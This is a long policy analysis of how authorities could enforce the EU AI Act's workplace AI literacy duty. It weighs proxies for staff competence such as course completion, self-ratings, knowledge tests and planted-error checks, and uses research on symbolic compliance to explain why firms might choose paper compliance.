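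Safety inspectors have some of the same advantages. Injuries are visible, employers must report serious ones, and it is easy to understand why an untrained forklift driver is dangerous. Injured workers and their unions also have good reason to ask what training the employer gave.

### The clerk's letter

Suppose the insurance broker's clerk sends a client a chatbot-drafted letter that wrongly says her policy covers flood damage. The client learns of the mistake three years later, when her cellar floods. By then the clerk may have left and the firm may have deleted her chats. The mistake could have come from the chatbot, an old template or the clerk herself. The solicitor before the Upper Tribunal also blamed an old document, and even with a hearing the panel could not find out whether it existed.

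The client wants her money and has no reason to ask whether the clerk had taken a course. The broker does not have to report the letter to the Bundesnetzagentur, which would probably hear of it only if it was already investigating the broker for something else. In that case, poor AI literacy could count as an aggravating factor.

Errors in office work come to light more often when an outsider checks the document. In 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government, after an academic noticed references to works that did not exist. The firm acknowledged using generative AI in preparing the report. Tenders, audit reports and scientific papers also have critical readers, so a regulator that waited for visible errors would mostly hear about errors in documents like these.

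It would hear much less about the consumer lender. If a credit officer trusts the scoring tool too much and turns down a good borrower, there is no fabrication for anyone to check, and the applicant sees only the refusal.

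## How well do records and test scores track competence?

An authority reading a lender's files cannot see whether the credit officer misread a refused borrower's score, and neither can the borrower. The authority has to infer competence from something easier to observe, which social scientists call a proxy measure. A good proxy rises when people become more competent and is hard to raise in any other way.

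The table ranks six of them by how closely they track competence, best first. The costs are for the consumer lender with 200 employees, at €35 an hour. The times for questionnaires and knowledge tests follow *A systematic review of AI literacy scales* (Lintner, 2024). The cost of planting errors is based on 20 hours of preparation and 15 minutes per employee.

| Measure | Cost to the lender | What it captures | How a firm can game it |
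| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed behaviour, such as catching a planted error | About €2,450 a round | Whether people notice a problem and act on it | Plant easy errors or warn staff |
| Knowledge test | About €1,050 a round | Whether people know the facts | Teach the answers, lower the pass mark, overlook staff who ask a chatbot |
| Incidents and complaints | A few hours a month | Mistakes that somebody noticed and reported | Discourage reports |
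| Courses completed | Almost nothing, because the training software counts them | Whether people reached the end | Shorten the course or let it run unattended |
| Staff self-ratings | About €700 a round | Confidence | Let staff know that high marks are welcome |
| Money spent | Nothing, because it is in the accounts | The price of the training | Buy something expensive |

Money comes last because price says so little about content, as Santander's expensively qualified but poorly prepared advisers showed.

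### What a completed course is worth

The best evidence on course records comes from computer security. Phishing emails trick people into clicking harmful links, and employers can send harmless imitations to see who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) analysed eight months of such tests in 2023 on 19,789 employees of the University of California San Diego's health system.

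All of these employees had to take a yearly security course with videos and quizzes. On average, 83.7 per cent were up to date when a test email arrived. The time since they had finished the course, which ranged from days to more than a year, made no significant difference to how often they clicked. The odds of clicking changed by a factor of 0.998 for every 30 days since the course. This comparison was not an experiment, and it could miss a benefit that never fades. But earlier studies found that the gains from such courses disappear within months, in which case recent trainees should have done better.

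In the other half of the study, a randomised experiment, employees who clicked on a test email saw one of four training pages, while a control group saw only an error message. People in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often on average. The choice of email mattered far more. About 1.8 per cent of recipients fell for a message about their Outlook password, and 30.8 per cent for one about a new vacation policy. A security manager who sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in December could therefore report a 94 per cent fall in the failure rate even if employees had learned nothing.

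Part of the explanation is that employees hardly looked at the material. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19 per cent lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who started one and gave up. Finishing a static page of advice brought no such benefit. Yet the generic static page had the highest completion rate, at 32.6 per cent, and the generic interactive exercise had the lowest, at 15.6 per cent. Choosing between them by completion rate would therefore have favoured the less effective format.

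People chose whether to finish, so the 19 per cent may partly reflect differences between those who did and those who did not. It is also uncertain how well the results apply to AI. Unlike a phishing email, a chatbot's invented figure is not written to deceive, though it may look just as convincing.

### What staff think they know

Of the 16 AI literacy scales Lintner found in the literature up to June 2024, 13 ask people to rate themselves. A typical item asks whether the respondent agrees with "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices." A questionnaire of this kind takes about six minutes to complete.

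Self-ratings have little to do with test results. In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) pooled three studies in which a total of 2,765 German-speaking adults rated themselves and took a test. The correlation was 0.055, which means self-ratings accounted for about 0.3 per cent of the variation in test scores. The 95 per cent interval ran from −0.047 to 0.156, so there may be no relationship at all. Verí treats the figure as exploratory because all three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same questionnaire, and the largest reported a correlation and a significance level that are inconsistent with each other.

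An independent study supports the same conclusion. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave 288 Taiwanese teachers a self-rating questionnaire and a multiple-choice test built on the same framework. Correlations between parts of the questionnaire and parts of the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. One group of 43 teachers rated themselves highly but did poorly on the test, while another group of 59 rated themselves low but scored close to average. When Zhang and colleagues analysed teachers with and without earlier AI literacy training separately, only the trained teachers included a group that overrated itself. This could mean that courses add more confidence than knowledge, but nobody had tested these teachers before their courses.

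In *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. People with higher AI literacy scores judged their own results less accurately, and those with more technical knowledge were more confident and less precise. The pattern was the same in a second study of 452 people, who could earn money for judging themselves accurately.

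In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a statement from the Finnish research institute HIIT, Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, called this a "very striking effect" and suggested that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. But the literacy scores came from a self-rating questionnaire, so the result may mostly reflect something simpler, that people who think highly of their AI skills also think highly of their answers. The study doesn't establish that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident. On either reading, a supervisor should not treat a workforce's confidence as evidence of its competence.

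Self-reports have some value. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire by Lau and colleagues that asks people about their habits, such as whether they verify what a chatbot tells them. People who scored higher judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with an AI tool. Asking people what they do seems to work better than asking how good they are. But these respondents had no reason to lie. Employees who knew their answers would go into a compliance file would soon learn to report good habits whether or not they had them.

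### What a knowledge test measures

It is harder for people to overstate their competence on a test with right and wrong answers than in a self-rating. Lintner found only three such tests, but researchers have since published several more. According to Verí, scores on GLAT, a 20-question multiple-choice test on generative AI, predicted how well students did on tasks with a chatbot better than their self-ratings did. AICOS-S has 12 questions and takes a few minutes. When its developers gave it to 2,131 German-speaking adults, half got about eight questions right or fewer.

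An employer can use norms like these to judge whether a clerk is about average, but not whether average is good enough for answering customers' letters. Verí found no validated pass mark for any workplace. Lintner also noted that nobody had examined the measurement error of any of the 16 older scales. Without knowing that error, an inspector cannot tell whether a clerk who scores seven is weaker than one who scores eight. Nobody had checked whether the scales work equally well across cultures either, which is a practical problem for a bank with branches in Lisbon and Warsaw. Interface concludes that the EU should develop validated measurement before it introduces any certificate.

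The more basic problem is that knowing about errors and catching them are different skills. A clerk may answer correctly that chatbots invent figures and then send out a letter with an invented figure in it. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, found this gap while training US Navy personnel to operate robots. They started with an established 30-question test, but one question assumed that people could recognise an AI because it would not understand irony, which was no longer true. They dropped 17 questions and wrote 13 new ones. Scores on neither version improved after training, and neither version predicted how well trainees did in a competition with practical tasks, such as choosing and labelling training data.

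One part of that competition was itself a multiple-choice quiz about situations at work. In one question, an AI system predicts failures of aircraft landing gear, but the engineers' reports used to check it contain vague entries such as "mechanical issue", and trainees had to work out how this would affect the system. Scores on this quiz did track performance on several of the practical tasks. Each course had only 13 trainees, and the comparison group had only five other service members, so the correlations could easily change with more people. The design is still a sensible model for testing the credit officers, because a question about what to do with a borrower whose income the scoring tool has misread is no harder to mark than a question about the definition of machine learning.

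### When trained people meet wrong advice

Two recent studies observed how trained people responded to an AI's mistakes. In the first, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers in Pakistan recruited 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, far more than most employers would offer. The course covered what chatbots can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Between June and August 2025, each doctor diagnosed six fictitious patients in 75 minutes and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician, a medical journal's summary service. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six patients.

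Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with correct recommendations scored 84.9 per cent on average, and doctors with flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 8.3 to 19.7. If the whole loss came from the three patients with errors, the doctors' accuracy on those patients fell by about 28 points. The flawed group also ranked the right diagnosis first less often, in 76.1 per cent of cases compared with 90.5 per cent.

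The trial shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors who have had 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every doctor in it had taken the course, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* has the same limitation, because all 60 doctors in that trial had AI training.

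The second study did have an untrained group, and its training helped. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, worked with 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school. Of these, 76 attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail, where they practised predicting whether a question would get a useful answer, trying it out and improving it. Two days later, all the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot, and half of these questions left out information the chatbot needed.

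Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5 per cent of the defective questions, and the others accepted 66.7 per cent. When pupils accepted one and got a poor answer, those from the workshop asked a follow-up question 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 27.9 per cent for the others. Workshop pupils were also better at telling adequate answers from inadequate ones, and they scored 11.4 out of 20 on their final answers, against 10.3 for the others. Self-ratings again had almost no correlation with final scores (0.01).

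The timetable decided which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start. Clerc and colleagues also left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test, and two days is a short time over which to test retention. They cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, which found that a brief AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on ChatGPT's wrong recommendations.

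These results are more consistent than they first appear. The French workshop improved pupils' judgement, but they still accepted about half of the defective questions, so training can help people catch more errors and leave them missing many. The workshop also had pupils practise the behaviour that the researchers later measured. Like the workshop, the lender's four-hour course includes practice, on old cases, while the ten-minute video does not.

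### How 98 per cent completion can hide most of the errors

Suppose the lender sends each of its 200 employees a letter drafted by the chatbot and asks them to check it. Each letter contains one error that the firm has planted, such as a wrong repayment date. Of the 200, 196 have completed the AI course, which is 98 per cent. The share of errors that the firm catches is

share caught = c × t + (1 − c) × u

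where c is the completion rate, t the share of errors that trained employees catch, and u the share that untrained employees catch. Assume that u is 30 per cent. The only thing that then varies is how much the course improves people's checking.

| Effect of the course | Trained employees catch | Errors caught | Errors missed out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 60 | 140 |
| 1.7 points, as in the phishing experiment | 31.7% | 63 | 137 |
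| 15 points, as with the French pupils' choice of questions | 45% | 89 | 111 |
| 40 points | 70% | 138 | 62 |

The effects in the second and third rows come from other kinds of behaviour, so those rows are only illustrations. The completion rate is 98 per cent in every row, but the number of errors the firm misses ranges from 62 to 140. The firm catches half of all errors only if trained employees catch slightly more than half of theirs.

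If the course raises the share of errors caught by 15 points, persuading the last four employees to finish it would catch less than one additional error on average. Improving the course so that trained employees catch 70 per cent of errors instead of 45 would catch 49 more. But a firm that reports completion rates to an authority has a reason to focus on the four employees and leave the course as it is.

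### Planting errors fairly

A test with planted errors needs some letters without errors. Otherwise an employee could pass by objecting to every letter. Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory, which compares how often someone reports an error when there is one with how often they report one when there isn't. They convert both rates into standard scores and subtract the second from the first. The result, called d′, is zero for someone who cannot tell letters with errors from letters without them.

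Suppose two credit officers each review ten bad recommendations from the scoring tool and ten good ones. Both reject eight of the bad ones. The first also rejects eight of the good ones, so her d′ is zero and she turns down sound borrowers as often as risky ones. The second rejects only two of the good ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.7. A count of errors caught would rate the two officers equally. The French pupils averaged a d′ of 0.53 after the workshop and 0.28 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The workshop had a clearer effect on what pupils did when they got a poor answer.

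The number of errors in the test matters too. Suppose an officer catches 70 per cent of errors in the long run and the inspector gives her three. She will catch one or none of them more than one time in five, so a bad result would be weak evidence about her competence. If ten such officers get three errors each, the group will catch 12 or fewer of the 30 less than once in a thousand tries, assuming the officers and errors are independent of one another. The test is therefore much better for judging a department than a person, but Article 26(2) concerns the person.

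Difficulty is the easiest thing to manipulate because, as with the phishing emails, a firm can choose errors that anyone would spot. Two firms' results are comparable only if an outsider sets the same errors for both. Staff also talk to one another, so those tested later may know what to look for.

Test scores are also harder to interpret if employees may use AI during the test, as they do at work. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, point out that a candidate can then paste the task into the chatbot and hand in its answer. They call the success rate of this strategy the question's "AI floor". The higher the floor, the less the question reveals about the person. In their model, a question keeps a fraction 1 − c/P of its usual information, where c is now the floor and P is the candidate's chance of success.

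If the chatbot alone succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and a candidate has a 50 per cent chance of doing the human part herself, her chance of success is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 80 per cent. The question then gives a quarter of the information it would give if the chatbot always failed alone, so the examiner needs four times as many questions for the same precision. Peh and colleagues recommend running the chatbot alone on every question before candidates see the question. In about 700 simulated runs, many familiar ways of making a task harder made no difference, because a current model could handle them unaided. In a trial of their marking scheme, one in 155 candidates who only copied the AI's answer reached the passing standard. They are designing a test on these principles, the SIAA Standard, but have not yet made the full case that its scores predict how people perform at work.

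Something similar could happen with the lender's letters if a clerk asked a second chatbot to check the first one's draft. This may be quite competent in an office that allows it. The credit officers are in a different position because the law will require a person who can overrule the tool.

### Incidents and complaints

Incident counts come closest to measuring what the law is meant to prevent, and they are easy to keep. But they track competence less well than tests do, because they also depend on many other things. A letter that wrongly promised flood cover three years ago may appear in this year's figures. A better chatbot lowers the count even if staff are no more competent, and a firm whose staff have just learned to report errors will record more of them at first.

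Comparisons across many firms are more informative. In contrast to their own results, Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 organisations in Korea in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer security incidents. Training might help in ways a test email doesn't measure, such as how quickly people report a problem. It might equally be that well-run organisations both train their staff and keep their software up to date.

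### What could support a sanction

Completion records are weak evidence of competence, but the amended Article 4 requires a firm to take measures, and Interface is right that a record can show that one took place. If a firm has no courses, no written guidance and no employee who remembers being told anything, an authority has enough evidence for an order, and for a fine where national law provides for one. But a firm cannot rebut the charge that its course ignored the scoring tool by showing that 98 per cent of staff completed it, and a completion rate of 80 per cent does not prove a breach.

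Article 26(2) will require competence itself. Of the six measures, only observed behaviour could support a finding against an officer, and only if she reviewed a reasonable number of good and bad cases that the firm had not chosen and was judged against a standard fixed beforehand. No such standard exists yet. Authorities could start with extreme cases, such as an overseer who approves every recommendation, including several that are plainly wrong.

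A low score on a knowledge test should prompt a conversation with the employee, because no pass mark has been validated for her job. The score becomes more serious if the firm saw it, concluded she was not ready and left her in charge anyway.

After a single incident, an authority is justified in asking what the employee had been told, and after several similar ones, in visiting the lender. It can use self-ratings and training budgets to decide which lender to visit first, but it should not use them to decide whether a lender broke the law.

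## When does a competence duty turn into paperwork?

An authority that supervises AI literacy will mostly see firms' records, and firms know this. A firm that teaches its staff little can produce records similar to those of a firm that trains its staff to be competent. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how something similar happened across the US economy after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work.

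### From a vague law to office procedures

*Organizations and Law*, a guide to Edelman's work from the podcast Talking About Organizations, explains that the Act prohibited discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin but did not clearly define it. Employers had to work out for themselves what to change. Suppose a factory in 1970 let each foreman promote whomever he liked. Its managers could not tell whether they had to promote more black workers, write down their criteria for promotion, or just get rid of openly prejudiced foremen.

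In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) traces what employers did next. Personnel managers and lawyers told them what the law required, usually in terms of the risk of lawsuits, and recommended measures an employer could point to in court, such as a written policy, a grievance procedure or an equal opportunity office. They also shared these ideas with colleagues elsewhere, so the same structures spread among employers. Each company's own staff then interpreted the law from day to day. A woman who thought she had lost a promotion because of her sex, for example, would take her complaint to an office that worked for her employer.

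Some of these structures had substance. In *Legal Environments and Organizational Governance* (1990), Edelman analysed the personnel practices of 52 organisations and found that the civil rights laws had made arbitrary management look illegitimate. Employers gave their staff formal procedures that no statute expressly required, so a vague law changed how firms operated.

The effect on discrimination was much weaker. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) reviews research showing that more women and minorities became managers where employers had to answer for concrete goals and timetables. Diversity training, the measure most like an AI course, had little effect. Many companies also set up equal opportunity offices but gave them no real authority over managers.

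### How judges came to trust the procedures

In the last stage, courts began to accept the structures as proof of compliance. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, examined a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly mentioned a company's policies, treated them as relevant, and inferred from them that the company had not discriminated.

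*Leopold v. Baccarat* (2000) shows how weak a policy could be and still protect an employer in court. A woman sued her employer over harassment by her supervisor. The company's complaints policy required employees to complain first to their immediate supervisor, in her case the person she accused, and did not protect them from retaliation. The court dismissed her objections to the policy and ruled for the company, observing that "any reasonable policy will do".

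By 1999, judges in over 35 per cent of district court opinions relied on at least one structure without examining whether it worked, compared with 20 to 30 per cent in the 1970s and 1980s. In the appeal courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30 per cent by the mid-1990s. Krieger and colleagues estimate that each structure a judge accepted in this way cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two thirds. One such structure would lower the sample's average chance of winning from 43 per cent to about 20 per cent. Structures that judges had examined and found adequate reduced the odds only slightly more.

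Krieger and colleagues had only the written opinions, so they cannot tell whether a policy persuaded the judge or justified a decision the judge had already made. But the pattern held when they compared opinions by the same judge. It was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, so a general bias towards employers is not a good explanation.

The risk of such deference is high for AI literacy because competence is hard to observe. Edelman and colleagues found that judges relied on structures most when the employee had little power and when the judges had to rule on something they could not observe, such as a manager's motive. European judges may be more sceptical, since the Court of Justice told them in the Bulgarian tax agency case to consider the practical effect of security measures.

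Under the amended Article 4, however, the judge's attitude matters less. American courts took decades to accept a policy as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, whereas EU legislators dropped the "sufficient level" of literacy from the duty less than eighteen months after it first applied. The legislators had not mistaken courses for competence, but an inspector will examine much the same file as if they had.

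### Compliance as insurance

Kimberly Krawiec, an American law professor, found a similar problem in corporate crime, securities and employment law. In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), she criticised rules that reduce a company's liability if it has an "effective" internal compliance programme. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, for example, a convicted company could receive a lighter sentence for having such a programme, even though it had failed to prevent the crime.

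Krawiec argued that companies can easily imitate such programmes and that courts can hardly judge afterwards whether the programmes worked. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore buy cheap protection. Honest companies have to buy the same programme, because some employee will eventually break a rule and the lack of a programme would then count against them. Society pays for the programmes and may get little prevention in return.

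Her account of diversity training shows how quickly a market can form around such rules. By 1995 the United States had more than 5,000 diversity trainers and consultants, and some personnel managers reported receiving up to thirty brochures a week. American companies were spending an estimated $200 to $300 million a year on this training, with mixed results.

Something similar could happen if authorities treat AI literacy as a mitigating factor in wider cases, as an Irish official suggested they might. A company facing a fine would then have good reason to present its course records, and checking what the course taught takes more work than counting certificates.

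Privacy law is a closer comparison, because it also imposes open duties on almost every firm that uses a technology. For *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) interviewed engineers, privacy professionals and executives of companies that sell compliance products. He concluded that "toothless trainings, audits, and paper trails" were replacing real protection. For instance, the GDPR requires firms to build privacy into their products "by design" but does not make clear what that involves, and advisers supply their own interpretations.

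Many of these advisers describe the danger as one to the company. The GDPR's impact assessment is meant to identify how a project could harm the people whose data a firm uses, but a firm that worries only about fines can treat it as a form to complete. A company lawyer told Waldman that many of the privacy programmes he had seen dealt more with fines, lawsuits and bad publicity. Waldman also notes that the US Federal Trade Commission brought only about ten privacy cases a year, so firms could settle on their own reading of the rules long before a court considered it. Firms have been just as free to settle on their own reading of Article 4.

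Waldman's evidence is mostly qualitative. He spoke to a small group of lawyers and privacy professionals at two conferences about how firms understand risk, but he did not measure how often firms with good paperwork violated people's privacy. His interviews are therefore better evidence of how compliance staff think than of how much harm follows.

### What advisers and course providers offer

The early stages that Edelman describes already appear in advice on Article 4. Cuatrecasas' *AI literacy obligation in EU companies* (2025), a law firm's guide to the original duty, correctly told employers that they needed no formal certificate. But it also said they had to document all their training, and it listed missing documents among the breaches that authorities could penalise. Article 4 requires no such records. Keeping records is sensible, but a busy manager could conclude from the guide that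 they are what the law requires.

Some course providers also link general courses to the duty. The day after the amendment entered into force, the German learning platform AI Campus welcomed it in *EU AI Act* (2026) and said that its free courses, including an introduction to AI and one on the essentials of the Act, supported compliance. AI Campus does not claim that these courses are enough. They may be a good start for an office that uses only a chatbot, but they cannot teach a credit officer when to overrule her employer's scoring tool.

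Certificates appeal to buyers because a personnel manager can order 200 of them in an afternoon and show them to anyone who asks, whereas she would have to explain and defend a session she had designed herself. A seller who presents a certificate as a legal requirement is misleading her. Nobody seems to have surveyed how many sellers do this.

Interface warns that an official certificate could itself become a box-ticking exercise and encourage untested courses. It also observes that company training often favours productivity and tool use over the tools' limits and possible harms. A firm that buys a course on writing better prompts may therefore have a certificate and faster staff but no better protection against invented figures.

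Governments can also create demand for such credentials. According to Interface, Britain wants to train 10 million workers in AI skills by 2030, and people who complete its short online courses earn a government-backed digital badge. The courses must meet a public benchmark, which is an advantage over an unregulated market. But officials trying to reach 10 million people have a reason to prefer courses that are easy to finish.

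### How much training firms provide

The surveys come mostly from Germany. Bitkom, the country's digital industry association, interviewed 513 working people by telephone in the spring of 2025. Its press release *Ein Fünftel wurde im Job zu KI geschult* (2025) reports that 20 per cent said their employer had trained them in using AI, with a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points. Another 6 per cent had been offered training but had not yet taken it, and 70 per cent had not been offered any.

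Not all of the 70 per cent worked for firms in breach. According to Bitkom's *Digitalisierung der Wirtschaft* (2026), only 17 per cent of German firms with at least 20 employees used AI in early 2025, and 41 per cent did a year later. Many respondents in the first survey therefore probably worked for firms that did not officially use AI, though Bitkom's president warned that many people use private AI apps for work.

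Silicon Saxony's *80 percent of companies teach digital skills* (2026) reports on a later survey of 604 firms, which covers digital skills in general. In it, 14 per cent of firms trained all or nearly all of their staff and 66 per cent trained only a few. Only 51 per cent had a strategy for such training, so at least 29 per cent trained people without one. Bitkom found that 40 per cent of firms named a lack of time as an obstacle, and 40 per cent named employees who did not want the training.

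In KPMG's *AI is transforming the German economy faster than expected* (2026), 84 per cent of companies nonetheless rated their employees as well or very well prepared for AI. KPMG sells advice on AI, and the employers gave these ratings without testing anyone. Firms may have trained many people since Bitkom's poll, but the gap between the two figures is at least a reason for an inspector to ask companies what their confidence is based on.

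These surveys did not examine the content of the courses, so they cannot show how much AI training is paper compliance. Official statistics do not help either, because Eurostat had no indicator for AI training when Cuatrecasas wrote its guide. In 2025, at least, German workers were much more likely to have had no AI training than to have had useless training.

### When the video is the cheaper choice

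A simple model explains why some firms do nothing, some buy a file and some train their staff. A firm that chooses between real training and a cheap file will choose real training if

C < B + p × q × S

C is the extra cost of real training, and B is the firm's benefit from having more competent staff. The expected penalty for paper compliance is the chance p of an inspection, times the chance q that the inspector recognizes that the file doesn't reflect real training, times the sanction S.

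For the consumer lender with 200 employees, the full programme costs €7,400 and the ten-minute video €1,200, so C is €6,200. Suppose the lender makes this choice every year, and the full programme saves it €4,000 a year in corrected letters and avoided disputes, while the video saves it nothing. The fine is €50,000, and the inspector recognises the video as inadequate half the time. If the authority reviews a firm once in 66 years, as in the earlier estimate, the expected penalty is 1/66 × 0.5 × €50,000, or about €380 a year. Adding the €4,000 saving brings the right-hand side to €4,380, which is less than €6,200, so the lender prefers the video to real training.

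The lender could also do nothing. An inspector would always notice this, but inspections are so rare that the expected fine is only about €760. The table compares the lender's yearly cost for all three choices, counting training, expected fines and the €4,000 saving.

| Situation | No measures | Video only | Full programme | Cheapest choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €50,000 fine, a review every 66 years, q = 50% | €760 | €1,580 | €3,400 | No measures |
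| €50,000 fine, a review every 3.5 years, q = 50% | €14,290 | €8,340 | €3,400 | Full programme |
| €50,000 fine, a review every 3.5 years, q = 10% | €14,290 | €2,630 | €3,400 | Video only |
| No fine | €0 | €1,200 | €3,400 | No measures |

Paper compliance is most attractive in the third row, where inspectors come often but rarely look beyond the file. If inspections were rare, the lender would not even buy the video. An authority that begins with quick checks of training records could therefore lead firms that now do nothing to buy videos. More visits help only if inspectors also question staff or read the course material.

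In Germany, which sets no fine for breaching Article 4, the last row applies unless the lender has some other reason to act. An order would only make it pay for training it had put off. The lender might still buy the video to reassure a business customer or to have something to show a civil court. Without legal pressure, it would choose the full programme only if doing so saved more than €7,400 a year.

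The chance of seeing through the file, q, depends on the law as well as on the inspector. Under the amended Article 4, an inspector may see how little the video taught and still be unable to prove a breach. A higher fine is a poor substitute for a higher q. With one review in 66 years and q at 10 per cent, the fine would have to exceed €1.45 million before the full programme became cheaper than the video.

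The benefit, B, includes only the lender's gains, not the applicants'. Krawiec also points out that managers may profit from misconduct while the company bears the losses. Likewise, a department head whose bonus depends on this year's costs may choose the video even when the full programme would be better for the lender.

### When commitments lead to real improvement

Firms do not always calculate like this, and some keep promises nobody forces them to keep. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to learn when a plant that had formally committed to regulating itself would follow through.

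Short and Toffel found that plants were more likely to follow through on a commitment to self-regulate when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can build on a firm's own motivation but cannot replace enforcement that deters.

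The result on surveillance fits the model, because close attention raises both p and q. The result on threats fits less easily, since a threat ought to make a plant lose more by breaking its promise. A plant under threat may commit mainly to escape the threat and lose interest once it has passed. Plants that volunteered may also have been better managed from the start.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) studied firms that voluntarily reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves. Regulators treated these firms more leniently in return. The firms' compliance and environmental performance both improved, which suggests that at least this kind of commitment was more than symbolic.

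These conditions favour banks over brokers. BaFin and the AFM already watch lenders closely, so a lender's literacy programme has a fair chance of being put into practice. Small brokers and their competitors rarely hear from a supervisor about AI. The finding about poor compliers is also discouraging, because the firms that most need to train their staff would be the least likely to carry out a plan written for the authority.

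Research on ISO 14001, the environmental management standard, has produced mixed results. A certified firm must set environmental goals, train staff and submit to audits, but the standard does not limit its emissions. In two 2005 articles, the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found that certified American plants cut their toxic emissions faster and spent less time in breach of air pollution rules than uncertified ones, even after adjusting for the fact that plants chose whether to seek certification.

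But when Olivier Boiral, a Canadian management professor, studied nine certified organisations in Canada, he described their adoption of the standard as largely ceremonial, with documents only loosely connected to daily work (in a 2007 article). Both findings can be true, because plants can improve on average even if some of their certificates mean very little. An inspector cannot tell from the certificate alone whether a particular plant has improved.

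The same will probably apply to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that also covers staff competence. A certified firm might well be better than average, which would justify visiting it later than others but not skipping the visit.

### What a file begun for show can still do

Compliance work done for show can also have real effects. A company that appoints a literacy officer to impress an authority still has to give her a salary, a budget and a title. If she takes the job seriously, she will ask which AI systems each department uses, and the company may get its first complete list. If she warns managers that the credit officers do not understand the scoring tool, the managers can no longer say they did not know.

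Waldman acknowledges part of this argument. Describing privacy as a risk to the company can persuade executives to take it seriously and give privacy staff a say in important decisions. The GDPR's maximum fine of 4 per cent of worldwide turnover helps privacy staff make that case. A literacy officer in Germany has no such figure to cite, at least until the stricter duty for high-risk systems applies.

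Records can also help the other side in a later case. Each structure that a judge examined and found inadequate raised the employee's odds of winning something nearly seventyfold, the strongest effect that Krieger and colleagues found. Part of this effect is automatic, since a judge who rejects the employer's main defence will often rule against the employer, but the cases show how a policy can become evidence against the employer that wrote it.

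In *McDowell v. Mississippi Power & Light* (1986), a woman lost a promotion, and the company defended the decision by citing its policy against employing relatives together. The court found that her promotion would not have breached the policy. The company had also ignored it for many men whose wives worked there, and had never mentioned it to her until she complained. Without a written policy, she would have found it harder to show that the company's explanation was false.

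A training file could be used against the lender in the same way. If the lender's course material instructs credit officers to check every rejection for missing income data, but the tool's logs show that nobody did, the lender's own records document the gap. This gives authorities a good reason to welcome even bad written plans.

But somebody has to read the file, because a firm that expects no one to read it loses little by filling it with nonsense. If the firm does expect the file to be read, it may write less on its lawyer's advice, since Article 4, unlike the GDPR, does not require firms to be able to demonstrate compliance.

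## Which changes would make the duty easier to enforce?

Legislators could copy the GDPR's requirement to demonstrate compliance into Article 4, which would give firms a reason to keep fuller records. But they rewrote the article only in July 2026, after months of negotiation, and are unlikely to amend it again soon. A modest change that works under the existing text may therefore be worth more than a better one that needs a new law.

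The options below range from dropping the duty to testing people's work. They differ in whether they help an inspector recognise a breach, make her more likely to find one, or give the firm a reason to change what its staff do.

### Encouragement in place of a duty

The Commission's 2025 proposal, which the telecoms associations backed, would have left AI literacy to encouragement and public training. Much of that support already exists. Finland's free course Elements of AI has had more than two million enrolments worldwide since 2018, according to Interface. The Bundesnetzagentur refers small German firms to a network of about 100 AI instructors, who advise them individually and run workshops. In November 2026 EU education ministers called on member states to adapt education and training at every level, including vocational courses (The Brussels Times, *EU calls for AI literacy at every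 level of education and work*, 2026).

The best argument for stopping there is that authorities cannot check most firms anyway. An unchecked duty may do little except increase sales of short training videos, whereas a good public course requires nothing from a small firm but its employees' time.

However, a firm that is free to choose will count only its own benefit. Without legal pressure, the consumer lender would choose its full training programme only if it saved the firm more than €7,400 a year, and those savings don't include better treatment of rejected applicants. Public support for firms is also limited. Germany has more than three million small and medium-sized firms, so each of the 100 instructors would have to serve over 30,000 of them.

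Supporters can reply that a duty without a fine doesn't change the lender's incentives. That is largely true in Germany, though an authority can order training under the duty and a claimant can cite it in court.

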